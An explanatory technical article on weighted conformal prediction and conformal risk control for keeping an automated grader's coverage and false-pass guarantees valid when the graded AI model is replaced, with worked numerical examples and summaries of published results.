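# Weighted conformal prediction for carrying a grader's guarantee from one AI model to its successor

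## Why a grader checked on one model needs a new guarantee for the next

Weighted conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching error guarantees to predictions when the labelled data come from one population and the new cases from another. Ordinary conformal prediction compares any predictor, however crude, with a modest number of labelled cases, then gives each new case a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The weighted version extends this by counting some labelled cases more than others, so that the labelled cases as a group resemble the new ones.

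Automated grading of AI models is one setting where old and new cases differ. A grader is an automated system, usually a language model itself, that scores another model's answers or marks them pass or fail (much of the research literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge"). Teams use graders because human reviewers are slow and expensive. They check a grader by comparing its results with human labels on a sample of answers, but those answers all come from one model. Suppose a team uses 200 human labels on an earlier model's answers to set the grader's threshold, then replaces that model with a successor. The team can run the grader on the successor's answers as often as it likes, but it has few or no human labels for them.

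Teams often switch models. In July 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published Jaeho Lee's *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model*, which measures how long each model stayed in first place on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language-model ability. The median stay was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The index includes every developer's models, so a team that buys from a single developer will switch less often. Even so, a team that wants new human labels for every switch has to keep paying for them.

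### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used form of the method is split conformal prediction, so called because the data that set the threshold stay separate from the data that built the predictor. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, lay it out in four steps. For a grader they come to this:

1. Take whatever the grader reports about a case $x$, where a case is a prompt with an answer. This might be a rating from 1 to 5, or the grader's probabilities for each rating.
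2. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, a number that grows as the candidate human label $y$ fits worse with the grader's report. The simplest choice is the absolute difference $|\hat y(x)-y|$ between the grader's rating and the candidate label.
3. Compute this score for each of the $n$ answers in the calibration set, using their actual human labels. Sort the scores and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the error rate the team will tolerate.
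4. For a new answer, keep every label whose score is at most $\hat q$. The prediction set is $C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le \hat q\}$.

With 200 labels and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is 180.9 rounded up, so the threshold is the 181st smallest score (a plain 90th percentile would be the 180th). If $k$ exceeds $n$, the convention is to make the threshold infinite, so the set contains every possible label. At 90% coverage, this happens with eight or fewer calibration labels.

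The guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that the set contains the human label:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

When the scores have no ties, coverage is also below $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, which for 200 labels is about 90.5%. Neither bound depends on how good the grader is. A bad grader leads to wide sets, which may be useless but still contain the human label at the guaranteed rate.

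The guarantee does depend on exchangeability. Random variables are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering; independent draws from a single distribution are the standard case. One step of the guarantee's proof fails when the model changes. The proof, as given in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), goes as follows.

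Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score that the new answer would get with its true human label. This score exists, although we can't compute it without knowing the label. If the $n+1$ cases are exchangeable, so are the $n$ calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$. Given the collection of these $n+1$ values but not their order, the new score is equally likely to be any one of them. It therefore falls at or below the $k$-th smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, and the choice of $k$ makes this at least $1-\alpha$.

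Comparing the new, unknown score $S_{n+1}$ with $\hat q$, the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ known scores, gives the same result as comparing it with the $k$-th smallest of all $n+1$ scores. If the new score is above $\hat q$, adding it to the list leaves the $k$-th smallest value unchanged, so the new score is above that value too. If it is at or below $\hat q$, it is also at or below the $k$-th smallest of the longer list. The human label is in the prediction set exactly when $S_{n+1}\le\hat q$.

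The 90% guarantee is marginal, meaning that the probability averages over the draw of both the calibration set and the new case. The probability can be lower than 90% for the particular 200 labels a team holds, or for long answers alone. The guarantee also requires the score function to be chosen without using the calibration labels. If a team tuned its grader's prompt on the same 200 answers, the calibration scores would be misleadingly small, and the new score would no longer be another draw from the same distribution.

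### Conformal intervals around a grader's ratings

The preprint *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tries the simplest version, with the absolute difference as the score. Four language models graded 240 machine-written summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The summaries came from SummEval, a public collection that includes human ratings. Averaged over 20 random splits into calibration and test halves, coverage exceeded the 90% target in all 16 combinations of grader and criterion.

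The sets were often close to useless, though. Their average size ran from 2.8 labels to almost 5, on a scale that has only five. For the grader Mistral-Small-3.1 on fluency, the average set held 4.99 labels and coverage was 100%, which is what one gets by answering "somewhere from 1 to 5" every time. Part of the trouble is ties: differences between whole-number ratings are whole numbers, so the threshold can only move in steps of a full point and coverage overshoots. (Gupta and Kumar also read the size of a set as a sign of how hard the document is to grade. There is some reason to doubt this. For a given threshold, the size depends only on where the grader's rating falls on the scale. At a threshold of 2, a rating of 3 gets all five labels and a rating of 5 gets three.)

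Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, get narrower intervals by using more of what the grader computes. They feed nine conformal methods the grader's logits, the raw numerical scores it assigns to each possible rating. One of these methods, conformalized quantile regression, first uses the logits to fit a low and a high estimate of the human rating. Its nonconformity score is the distance from the actual rating to the nearer end of that range, counted as positive if the rating is outside the range and negative if it is inside. The method then widens the range by the threshold $\hat q$ at each end, or narrows it if $\hat q$ is negative.

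The graders were GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The data were 1,600 summaries from SummEval, 1,400 dialogue summaries, and four sets of reasoning answers with about 200 cases each. Sheng and colleagues split each dataset at random into a calibration half and a test half, repeated this with 30 random seeds, and aimed for 90% coverage.

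On SummEval, the method's coverage is close to its target. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, conformalized quantile regression covered between 90.9% and 94.2% of the human ratings, depending on the criterion. Its intervals were 1.15 points wide for consistency and 2.87 points wide for coherence, on a scale whose ends are four points apart. Another of the nine methods, R2CCP, stayed within one percentage point of the target with somewhat narrower intervals.

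Results were worse on the reasoning sets. Conformalized quantile regression kept its coverage above 95%, but its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide. CHR, a method that builds its intervals from histograms, had coverage of only 69% to 79%. Rounding the interval endpoints to ratings that people can give raised this to between 79% and 83%, still well short of the target.

Sheng and colleagues suspect that the small number of samples caused the low coverage. That can't be the whole explanation, because the coverage theorem holds at every sample size, and chance variation over 30 random splits of 200 cases should amount to about one percentage point. The steps around the theorem are a more likely cause. These methods fit a model before they compute any scores, and with a hundred or so cases, coarse intervals or any leak between fitting and calibration could reduce coverage considerably. A team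 should therefore measure coverage on held-out labels even where a theorem promises it.

For a team about to change models, the random split matters more than any of these numbers, because it makes the calibration and test halves exchangeable by construction. SummEval pools the output of 16 summarisation systems on the same 100 documents, so a random split puts every system in both halves. The experiments are good evidence that conformal intervals built around a grader's ratings can work when the graded systems stay the same, but they don't test what happens when the intervals are calibrated on labels from some systems and applied to another.

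### Two models, two distributions

To see what a change of model does, write $q$ for a prompt, $a$ for an answer and $y$ for the human label. A labelled case arises in three stages: someone picks a prompt, a model answers it, and a person labels the answer. Suppose the prompts come from the same source before and after the switch, with distribution $\rho(q)$, and that the people labelling (or who would label, if anyone asked them) follow the same rule $h(y\mid q,a)$. Then the earlier model and the successor give the distributions

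$$p_0(q,a,y)=\rho(q)\,\pi_0(a\mid q)\,h(y\mid q,a),\qquad p_1(q,a,y)=\rho(q)\,\pi_1(a\mid q)\,h(y\mid q,a),$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the two models' distributions over answers. Only the middle factor differs. This is a generous setup. In practice users may bring different prompts to a new model, and labellers come and go.

Even in this setup, exchangeability fails because the $n$ calibration cases come from $p_0$ and the new case comes from $p_1$. Suppose one in five of the earlier model's answers is long, and half of the successor's are. The chance that a given calibration answer is long and the new one is short is $0.2\times0.5=0.10$, while the chance of the reverse is $0.8\times0.5=0.40$. If the two cases were exchangeable, these chances would be equal.

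So the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place among the $n+1$, and the step of the proof that turned a rank into a probability no longer holds. Coverage may fall below 90%, or it may rise if the successor's answers happen to be easier to grade. The theorem doesn't establish which. Collecting more labels on the earlier model's answers doesn't help, since that only gives a more precise estimate of a threshold that suits the earlier model.

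Whether the old labels can still be used depends on how the two distributions differ, which in turn depends on how a case is described. Let $x$ be what the analyst records about a case, which could be the full prompt and answer or something much coarser, such as the grader's score and the answer's length.

**Covariate shift** means that the distribution of cases changes, $p_1(x)\neq p_0(x)$, while the distribution of the human label given the case stays the same, $p_1(y\mid x)=p_0(y\mid x)$.

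**Conditional shift** is a change in the distribution of the human label given the described case, so that $p_1(y\mid x)\neq p_0(y\mid x)$ for some $x$. It will often occur alongside a change in $p(x)$.

**Overlap** means that every kind of answer the successor gives could also have come from the earlier model: $p_0(x)>0$ wherever $p_1(x)>0$.

If $x$ is the full prompt and answer, the setup above rules out conditional shift, because $p_0(y\mid x)$ and $p_1(y\mid x)$ both equal the labelling rule $h$. A coarser $x$ makes conditional shift possible. Many different answers share a description like "short, grader score 4", and $p(y\mid x)$ is an average of $h$ over them. The two models can give different answers that fit the same description. For example, the earlier model's short, well-scored answers might be mostly correct, while the successor's are fluent but wrong in a way the grader misses.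 The average then changes even though the labelling rule does not. The same pair of models can therefore show covariate shift under one choice of $x$ and conditional shift under another.

The fullest description is not always the best choice, because more detail leaves less overlap between the two models' answers. Two models rarely produce the same long answer word for word, so a finite set of labelled answers from the earlier model will almost never contain the successor's exact answers, even where the earlier model could in principle have produced them.

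Covariate shift and overlap together make a repair possible. Under covariate shift, the old cases differ from the successor's only in their mix. The weight $w(x)=p_1(x)/p_0(x)$, also called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable a case is under the successor than under the earlier model. Overlap keeps that ratio finite. Given the weights, a weighted quantile can replace the ordinary one in step 3.

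### An example with two kinds of answer

A case with just two kinds of answer is enough to show the arithmetic. A team has human labels on 200 of the earlier model's answers, 160 short and 40 long. The grader passes an answer if its score clears a fixed threshold. The quantity of interest is the false-pass rate, the share of all answers that the grader passes and a human would fail. (This is an error rate and not a coverage probability. A close relative of conformal prediction, conformal risk control, handles it.)

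| | Short answers | Long answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled answers from the earlier model | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Passed by the grader, rejected by humans | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| False-pass rate | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Share of the earlier model's answers | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of the successor's answers | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The 5% and 20% are shares of all answers in each group, including those the grader fails. The example treats them as the true rates, but in practice 8 out of 40 would leave a wide margin of error around 20%.

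Suppose the grader wrongly passes 5% of short answers and 20% of long ones, whichever model wrote them. If 20% of the earlier model's answers are long, its false-pass rate is $0.8\times5\%+0.2\times20\%=8\%$. If half of the successor's answers are long, the rate rises to $0.5\times5\%+0.5\times20\%=12.5\%$. A team with a 10% limit would meet it on the earlier model and exceed it on the successor, with the same grader, threshold and labellers. Overall coverage can change in the same way, because it is an average of the coverage in each group, weighted by that group's share of the answers.

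In this example $x$ is the length group, and the shift is a covariate shift because the rate of wrong passes within each group stays the same. The 200 old labels can't confirm this assumption about the successor. If the grader wrongly passed 10% of the successor's short answers instead of 5%, the true rate would be 15%, but a correction that used only the change in lengths would still give 12.5%. Overlap holds because the earlier model did produce some long answers, 40 of them in the labelled sample. If it had produced none, the team would have no labelled long answers to reweight, even though long answers make up half of the successor's output.

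## Reweighting the earlier model's labels to get coverage

In the example with short and long answers, long answers make up a fifth of the labelled sample but half of the successor's output. The correction gives each short label a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and each long label a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$. The 160 short labels then have a total weight of 100, and so do the 40 long ones, which matches the successor's even split.

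Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to use such weights in conformal prediction and still prove coverage at the chosen level. Their method changes only the threshold, leaving the grader, the nonconformity score and the human labels as they were.

### The weighted threshold

For a new answer with description $x$, the split version of the method goes as follows:

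1. Find the weight $w(X_i)$ of each of the $n$ calibration answers, and the weight $w(x)$ of the new answer.
2. Divide every weight by the total, so that the resulting shares sum to one:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j)+w(x)},\qquad p_{n+1}(x)=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j)+w(x)} .$$

3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their shares, starting from the smallest score. The threshold $\hat q_w(x)$ is the first score at which the running total reaches $1-\alpha$. If the total never gets that far, the threshold is infinite.
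4. Keep every label $y$ with $s(x,y)\le \hat q_w(x)$.

The new answer gets a share of the weight in step 2, but that share is never added to the running total in step 3. The new answer's score depends on a human label nobody has, so the method cautiously treats the score as infinite. When all the weights are equal, every share is $1/(n+1)$ and the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction.

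The theorem needs the calibration cases to be independent draws from $p_0$ and the new case to be an independent draw from $p_1$. It also needs covariate shift, overlap and the true weights. Given all that,

$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

for any number of labels and any score function chosen without looking at them. In practice a team has to estimate the weights, which costs some of this guarantee.

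Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the threshold, because the constant cancels in the shares. A team that knows only that long answers should get four times the weight of short ones can use weights of 4 and 1. The threshold depends on the new answer through $w(x)$, so two new answers can have different thresholds. This hardly matters with 200 labels, because a short new answer accounts for 0.3% of the total weight and a long one for 1.2%.

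The weighted guarantee has no matching upper bound on coverage. The unweighted bound exists because each score adds only $1/(n+1)$ to the running total, whereas a single heavily weighted label can add much more. Tibshirani and colleagues note that a useful upper bound doesn't seem possible without further conditions on the weights. A weighted threshold can therefore be much too cautious without violating the theorem.

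### Why the weights restore the guarantee

If we draw one calibration answer and one new answer, the chance that only the new one is long is 0.40, and the chance that only the calibration one is long is 0.10, as worked out earlier. So if we see one long answer and one short answer without knowing which is new, the long one is new with probability $0.40/(0.40+0.10)=0.8$. The weights of the long and short answers give the same probability, $2.5/(2.5+0.625)=0.8$.

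The general proof does this for all $n+1$ cases together. Write $z_i$ for the case $x_i$ with its label $y_i$. The joint density of $n$ draws from $p_0$ and one from $p_1$ is

$$p_0(z_1)\cdots p_0(z_n)\,p_1(z_{n+1})\;=\;w(x_{n+1})\prod_{i=1}^{n+1}p_0(z_i).$$

This rewriting relies on covariate shift, which makes the label terms cancel in $p_1(z)/p_0(z)$ and leaves $w(x)$.

The product on the right is the same in every order, so the order matters only through the weight of whichever case comes last. Tibshirani and colleagues call variables like these weighted exchangeable. (Their definition is broader: the joint density must be a product of one weight function per variable and a function that ignores order.)

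So, given the collection of $n+1$ cases but not their order, case $j$ is the new one with probability $w(x_j)/\sum_i w(x_i)$. In the unweighted proof, this probability was $1/(n+1)$ for every case. The new score is therefore at or below the weighted $1-\alpha$ quantile of all $n+1$ scores with probability at least $1-\alpha$. As in the unweighted proof, the new score is unknown when the threshold is computed, but replacing it with infinity in that computation doesn't change whether it exceeds the threshold.

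Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version in which the weights may depend on the human label as well as the case. It holds for any shift between two overlapping distributions, including conditional shift. But computing those weights requires knowing how people would label the successor's answers, and the team lacks that information.

### Nine scores worked by hand

Suppose a team has nine calibration scores, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and wants 80% coverage. The scores 0.8 and 0.9 come from long answers and the other seven from short ones. Within each length group, the successor's scores have the same distribution as the earlier model's.

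The unweighted threshold is the eighth smallest score, because $10\times0.8=8$. That is 0.8. For the weighted threshold, the nine calibration weights sum to $7\times0.625+2\times2.5=9.375$. A short new answer brings the total to 10, and a long one brings it to 11.875. The running totals are then:

| Calibration scores up to | Unweighted | Weighted, short new answer | Weighted, long new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
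| 0.7 | 70% | 43.8% | 36.8% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 68.8% | 57.9% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 93.8% | 78.9% |
| Threshold | 0.8 | 0.9 | infinite |

For a short answer, the total weight passes 80% at a score of 0.9. For a long answer, it reaches only 78.9% because the new answer has the other 21.1%, so the threshold is infinite.

With an infinite threshold, the grader's user sees "1 to 5" on a five-point scale, or "pass or fail" on a binary one. The team has too few labels on answers of this kind to give a narrower set at 80% coverage. This doesn't mean that the answer is bad or the grader is broken, but it is sensible to treat the answer as ungraded and send it to a person. Here, one more calibration label, on either a short or a long answer, would have made the threshold finite.

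The threshold is infinite exactly when $w(x)>\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sum_i w(X_i)$. With the 200 labels of the earlier example and a 90% target, the right-hand side is about 22, far above the weight of a long answer. The threshold would therefore be infinite only for a kind of answer more than about 22 times as common under the successor as under the earlier model. The earlier model's labels provide the least information about such answers, so it is reasonable for the method to fail on them.

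Sets that contain every label inflate the coverage figure, though. Half of the successor's answers are long. If all of those get every label, the sets for short answers need to contain the human label only 60% of the time for the average to reach 80%. A team that reports coverage should also report the share of sets that contain every label.

The weighted threshold is set for the successor's whole mix of answers, so coverage for one length group can be far from 80%. In the table, the short answers have a threshold of 0.9, although no short calibration answer scored above 0.7. When there are only a few groups and plenty of labels in each, it is simpler to compute a separate unweighted threshold within each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this method, which gives coverage in every group. Under covariate shift, that coverage carries over to the successor without weights, since nothing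 within a group has changed. A team with 160 short labels and 40 long ones should probably use this method. Weighting is more useful when the description $x$ takes too many values to give each one its own threshold.

### The airfoil experiment and the effective sample size

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils (wing sections), each with five features such as frequency and air speed. In each of 5,000 trials, they randomly split the data, using one quarter to fit a linear regression, one quarter for calibration and half for testing. They built a shifted test set by resampling from the test half with probabilities proportional to $\exp(x_5-x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the logarithm of the frequency and $x_5$ the logarithm of a thickness measurement. The target coverage was 90%.

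On the unshifted test set, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of the measurements on average. On the shifted set, they covered 82.2%. Weighting by the true $w$ raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated from the features raised it to 91.0%. These were favorable conditions for testing the theorem. The experimenters created the shift themselves, so covariate shift held by construction and the true weights were known. When one language model replaces another, covariate shift may not hold and the true weights are unknown.

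The coverage in individual trials varied more with weighting than without. A weighted quantile leans on a few heavy observations, so it behaves like a quantile from a smaller sample. The usual rough measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

For the 200 graded answers, the weights sum to 200 and their squares sum to $160\times0.390625+40\times6.25=312.5$, so $n_{\text{eff}}=200^2/312.5=128$. The 200 weighted labels therefore give about the same precision as 128 unweighted ones. The team can calculate this before labeling any of the successor's answers, because the formula uses only the weights.

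Tibshirani and colleagues checked that the effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, explains the extra spread in coverage. They ran ordinary conformal prediction on the unshifted test set with only $n_{\text{eff}}$ calibration points, and the resulting histogram of coverage closely matched the weighted one. But the weighted intervals were longer than ordinary intervals from equally few points. They attribute this to the regression, which they had fitted to the old distribution and never adjusted. A grader whose prompt suits the earlier model's style would have the same problem. Weighting can widen its sets enough to restore coverage, but it doesn't make the grader more accurate on the successor's outputs.

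The effective sample size depends heavily on which features go into $x$, and it can drop very quickly. In large samples it is about $n/(1+\chi^2)$, where the chi-square divergence $\chi^2$ is the average squared weight under the earlier model, minus one. For answer length alone, $1+\chi^2$ is 1.5625. If $x$ contained ten independent yes-or-no features, each shifting as much as length does, the factors would multiply to $1.5625^{10}\approx 87$, and 200 labels would give an effective sample size of about two.

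*Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026, preprint) reports a simulation near that extreme. With 500 calibration points and a chi-square divergence of about 500, the effective sample was roughly one point, and 38% of the test cases got an infinite threshold even though the weights were exact. The preprint also includes a proof that, for a fixed score function, no rule for choosing a threshold can keep its typical coverage error below the order of $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)/n}$ on every problem.

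### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

Like the unweighted guarantee, the weighted one is marginal. If a team uses a single threshold on thousands of answers and its calibration set happens to put that threshold too low, coverage will be too low for all of them.

For ordinary split conformal prediction, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage of a finished threshold follows a Beta distribution if the calibration cases are independent draws (exchangeability alone isn't enough) and no scores are tied. With 200 labels and a 90% target, that distribution has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, and true coverage is below 90% for about 47% of calibration sets. Raising the threshold from the 181st smallest score to the 188th cuts that 47% to about 3%.

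This turns a marginal guarantee into a high-probability one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the calibration set in hand gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. Much of the literature calls such guarantees "training-conditional" or "PAC" (probably approximately correct).

With weights there is no such simple formula. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, gave bounds for this case. Let $E$ be the share of the successor's answers whose human label falls outside the prediction set, for a given calibration set, and let $B$ be the largest possible weight. They proved that

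$$P\!\left(E>\alpha+\Big(\sqrt{2B\log(4/\delta)}+2C\Big)\sqrt{B/n}\right)\le\delta ,$$

where $C$ is a universal constant whose value is unknown.

The inequality shows that the error shrinks as $n$ grows and worsens as $B$ grows, but it can't certify a threshold. With 200 labels, $B=2.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the allowance on top of $\alpha$ is 52 percentage points, even if $C$ is set to zero. Pournaderi and Xiang also covered weights with no maximum by adding terms for the chance that a weight exceeds a chosen cutoff.

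*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026, preprint) removes the unknown constant with a short argument. Suppose the weighted threshold misses more than $\alpha+\gamma$ of the successor's answers. Then it lies below a fixed score $q$, chosen so that at most $1-\alpha-\gamma$ of the successor's answers score lower than $q$. The calibration answers scoring below $q$ must hold at least $1-\alpha$ of the weight, or the threshold would have been higher. Their weighted share therefore exceeds the successor's true share below $q$ by at least $\gamma$. This can happen only if a sum of $n$ independent, bounded quantities strays from its mean, and a standard inequality limits how often it does.

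How often this happens depends on the variance of that sum, which rare large weights can increase. Most of the variance comes from answers outside the prediction set, and it grows with their weights. The crudest bound gives all of these answers the maximum weight $B$. But they make up only about a fraction $\alpha$ of the successor's answers, so their average weight can't be much more than the average for the fraction $\alpha$ with the largest weights. If the bound uses this tail average, the effective number of labels in its leading term is $n$ divided by the tail average, rather than $n/B$. The maximum weight appears only in smaller terms.

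In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of the test population. For a grader, this might be answers in a programming language that the earlier model almost never used. The weight is about 21 inside the subgroup and 0.99 outside it. With $\alpha=5\%$, the tail average is 5.2, because the subgroup fills about a fifth of the top 5%. The bound on the variance is a quarter of what it would be using the maximum weight.

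To certify a threshold, the team runs the weighted quantile at a raised level $1-\alpha+\gamma$, with $\gamma$ computed from the weights, $n$ and $\delta$. In the length example, half of the successor's answers have the maximum weight of 2.5, so the tail average is also 2.5 and the refinement hardly helps. For 200 labels, $\alpha=10\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, $\gamma$ is about 0.090, so the team has to run the quantile at 99% to certify 90% coverage. Only 1% of the weight may then lie above the threshold. That is less than the weight of one long answer, so the threshold can't be lower than the highest score among the 40 long answers. With 1,000 labels, the required level drops to about 93.8%.

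Some of that is slack in the inequality. Pournaderi also derives the actual spread of coverage for large samples. For the 200 labels, the standard deviation is about 2.7 percentage points if scores and weights are unrelated, and 3.3 if the worst-scoring tenth of the successor's answers are all long. If the true spread were known, a margin of 1.65 standard deviations would be enough for 95% confidence, and the certified $\gamma$ is well above that.

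For a sample this small, discarding some labels can work better. Park and colleagues proposed keeping each calibration answer with probability $w/B$ and applying an exact binomial bound to those that remain. In the length example, this keeps all 40 long answers and about a quarter of the short ones, leaving around 80 labels split evenly between long and short answers, as in the successor's output. With exactly 80, the binomial bound allows three scores above the threshold, so the threshold is much less extreme than the 99% level. However, the labels are chosen at random, so two analysts with the same data can get different thresholds.

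Pournaderi's experiments show that a correction is needed but widens the intervals. On four public regression datasets with artificial shifts, the ordinary weighted threshold fell short of its 90% target for 47% to 53% of calibration sets. The version with the raised level met the target in all 1,000 draws per dataset, although it was allowed to miss in 5% of them. Its intervals were 12% wider than the uncorrected ones on the easiest of the original shifts and about twice as wide on the hardest. On the smallest dataset, which had 500 calibration points and a maximum weight of 7.1, they were 94% wider.

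In the rare-subgroup design with 2,000 calibration points, Park and colleagues' method gave intervals 37% wider than the uncorrected ones, because it divides the weights by their maximum, 21, when discarding labels and so keeps only about 100. The raised weighted quantile gave intervals 23% wider. Capping every weight at 1 before discarding labels, and aiming for 4% error instead of the 5% target to offset the known bias, reduced the extra width to 12%.

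The cap works because it gives the subgroup very little weight. A group that makes up 1% of the successor's answers can have the wrong prediction set every time without pushing the overall error past 5%, and 2,000 labels from the earlier model would contain about one example of it. A team that cares about that group needs labels from it, regardless of the certificate for the whole population.

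## Bounding the grader's error rate with reweighted labels

A prediction set is of limited use when the grader only passes or fails answers, because the set contains either one label or both, and a set with both doesn't indicate whether the answer should pass. A team with such a grader usually wants to know how often it will pass an answer that a person would reject. In the example with short and long answers, this false-pass rate was 8% on the earlier model and 12.5% on the successor, which exceeded the 10% limit.

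*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends split conformal prediction from coverage to error rates of this kind. The method also has a weighted version, which can use the labels on the earlier model's answers for the successor, much as before.

### Conformal risk control

The method needs a setting $\lambda$ that makes the grader more cautious as it rises. Let $\lambda$ be the pass mark, so that the grader passes an answer when its score is above $\lambda$. For calibration answer $i$, the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if the grader passes the answer at that mark and the human label is "fail", and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then the false-pass rate. (Losses can also take values in between. A team might charge 1 for passing a dangerous answer and 0.2 for passing a sloppy one.)

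For every answer, the loss must never rise as $\lambda$ rises or exceed a known maximum $B$, which is 1 here. There must also be some value of $\lambda$ at which every loss is within the limit. A pass mark that no score can exceed meets this condition because no answer passes.

The rule picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\ \le\ \alpha .$$

If the cases are exchangeable, the resulting mark $\hat\lambda$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\le\alpha$. The extra $B$ stands for the new answer, which the rule counts as a false pass because it has no human label. If the loss is instead 1 whenever a prediction set misses the human label, the rule gives the ordinary split conformal threshold.

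To see why this works, suppose we knew the new answer's label, and let $\lambda'$ be the smallest mark at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most $\alpha$. This mark depends on the collection of cases but not on their order. Given the collection, the new answer is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is at most $\alpha$. The mark $\hat\lambda$ is at least as high as $\lambda'$, because assuming the worst about the new answer makes the condition harder to meet. The bound also holds at $\hat\lambda$ because a higher mark can't increase the loss, an assumption that only this last step needs.

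The rule is not much stricter than it needs to be. If the calibration cases are independent, the grader's scores are continuous and the limit binds, the expected loss is at most $2B/(n+1)$ below $\alpha$, or about one percentage point with 200 labels. This bound can fail for a grader that scores from 1 to 5, because moving the pass mark by one point can remove a large share of the passes.

Like ordinary conformal coverage, the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that an image model missed, using 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits, the share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

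### The false-pass rate on the successor's answers

For covariate shift with known weights, the plain average becomes a weighted one. It uses the same shares $p_i(x)$ as the weighted threshold for coverage, with $p_{n+1}(x)$ as the new answer's share. For a new answer with description $x$, Angelopoulos and colleagues pick the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$p_1(x)\,L_1(\lambda)+\dots+p_n(x)\,L_n(\lambda)+p_{n+1}(x)\,B\ \le\ \alpha .$$

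The proof is the same, except that case $j$ is the new case with probability proportional to its weight. The expected loss on the successor's answers is at most $\alpha$, even if the weights have no upper limit.

In the example, the grader wrongly passed eight short answers, each with a weight of 0.625, and eight long ones, each with a weight of 2.5. These 16 false passes have a total weight of $8\times0.625+8\times2.5=25$.

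| | Unweighted | Weighted, short new answer | Weighted, long new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes among the labels | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| Added for the new answer | 1 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Total weight | 201 | 200.625 | 202.5 |
| Figure to compare with the 10% limit | 8.5% | 12.8% | 13.6% |

The current pass mark meets the limit on the unweighted figure but exceeds it on both weighted ones, so the team has to raise the mark for the successor. It can stop once three of the eight wrongly passed long answers fail, which lowers the weight of the false passes to 17.5 and the weighted figures to 9.0% and 9.9%. Failing all eight wrongly passed short answers instead wouldn't be enough, because the long ones alone weigh 20, which still gives more than 10%. A higher mark will also fail some good answers, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many.

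The formula can give short and long answers different pass marks, which may be hard to explain to people who use the grades. A team can instead compute the mark for the largest weight and apply it to every answer. That mark is never lower than the mark for a smaller weight, so the guarantee still holds.

For a fixed pass mark, each percentage in the table is at least the true rate on average over calibration sets and new answers. It is not a confidence limit, because the percentage computed from a particular set of 200 labels can be below the true rate.

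Angelopoulos and colleagues bound how much the error rate can rise if the team skips the weights and keeps the old mark. Their bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and adds it once for every calibration case. The shift in length alone has a distance of 0.3, so with 200 labels the bound adds 60 to an error rate that can't exceed 1. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound when the new answer is independent of the calibration set. The mark is then fixed before the new answer arrives, so changing that answer's distribution can raise the expected loss by at most 0.3, from 10% to 40%. This is still far too loose to be useful, and the weighted rule is much better when the weights are known.

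### Errors among the verdicts that the grader issues

Many teams let the grader refer doubtful cases to a person. They then care about the selective error rate, the share of wrong verdicts among those the grader issues on its own.

Suppose the team treats a pass as final and sends every failed answer to a reviewer. Say the grader passed 120 short answers and 20 long ones, and 16 of those 140 passes were wrong. The selective error rate on the earlier model is $16/140=11.4\%$. For the successor, the passes have a total weight of $120\times0.625+20\times2.5=125$ and the false passes have a weight of 25, so the rate is $25/125=20\%$. The selective error rate rises more than the false-pass rate because the successor's answers contain both more false passes and fewer passes overall.

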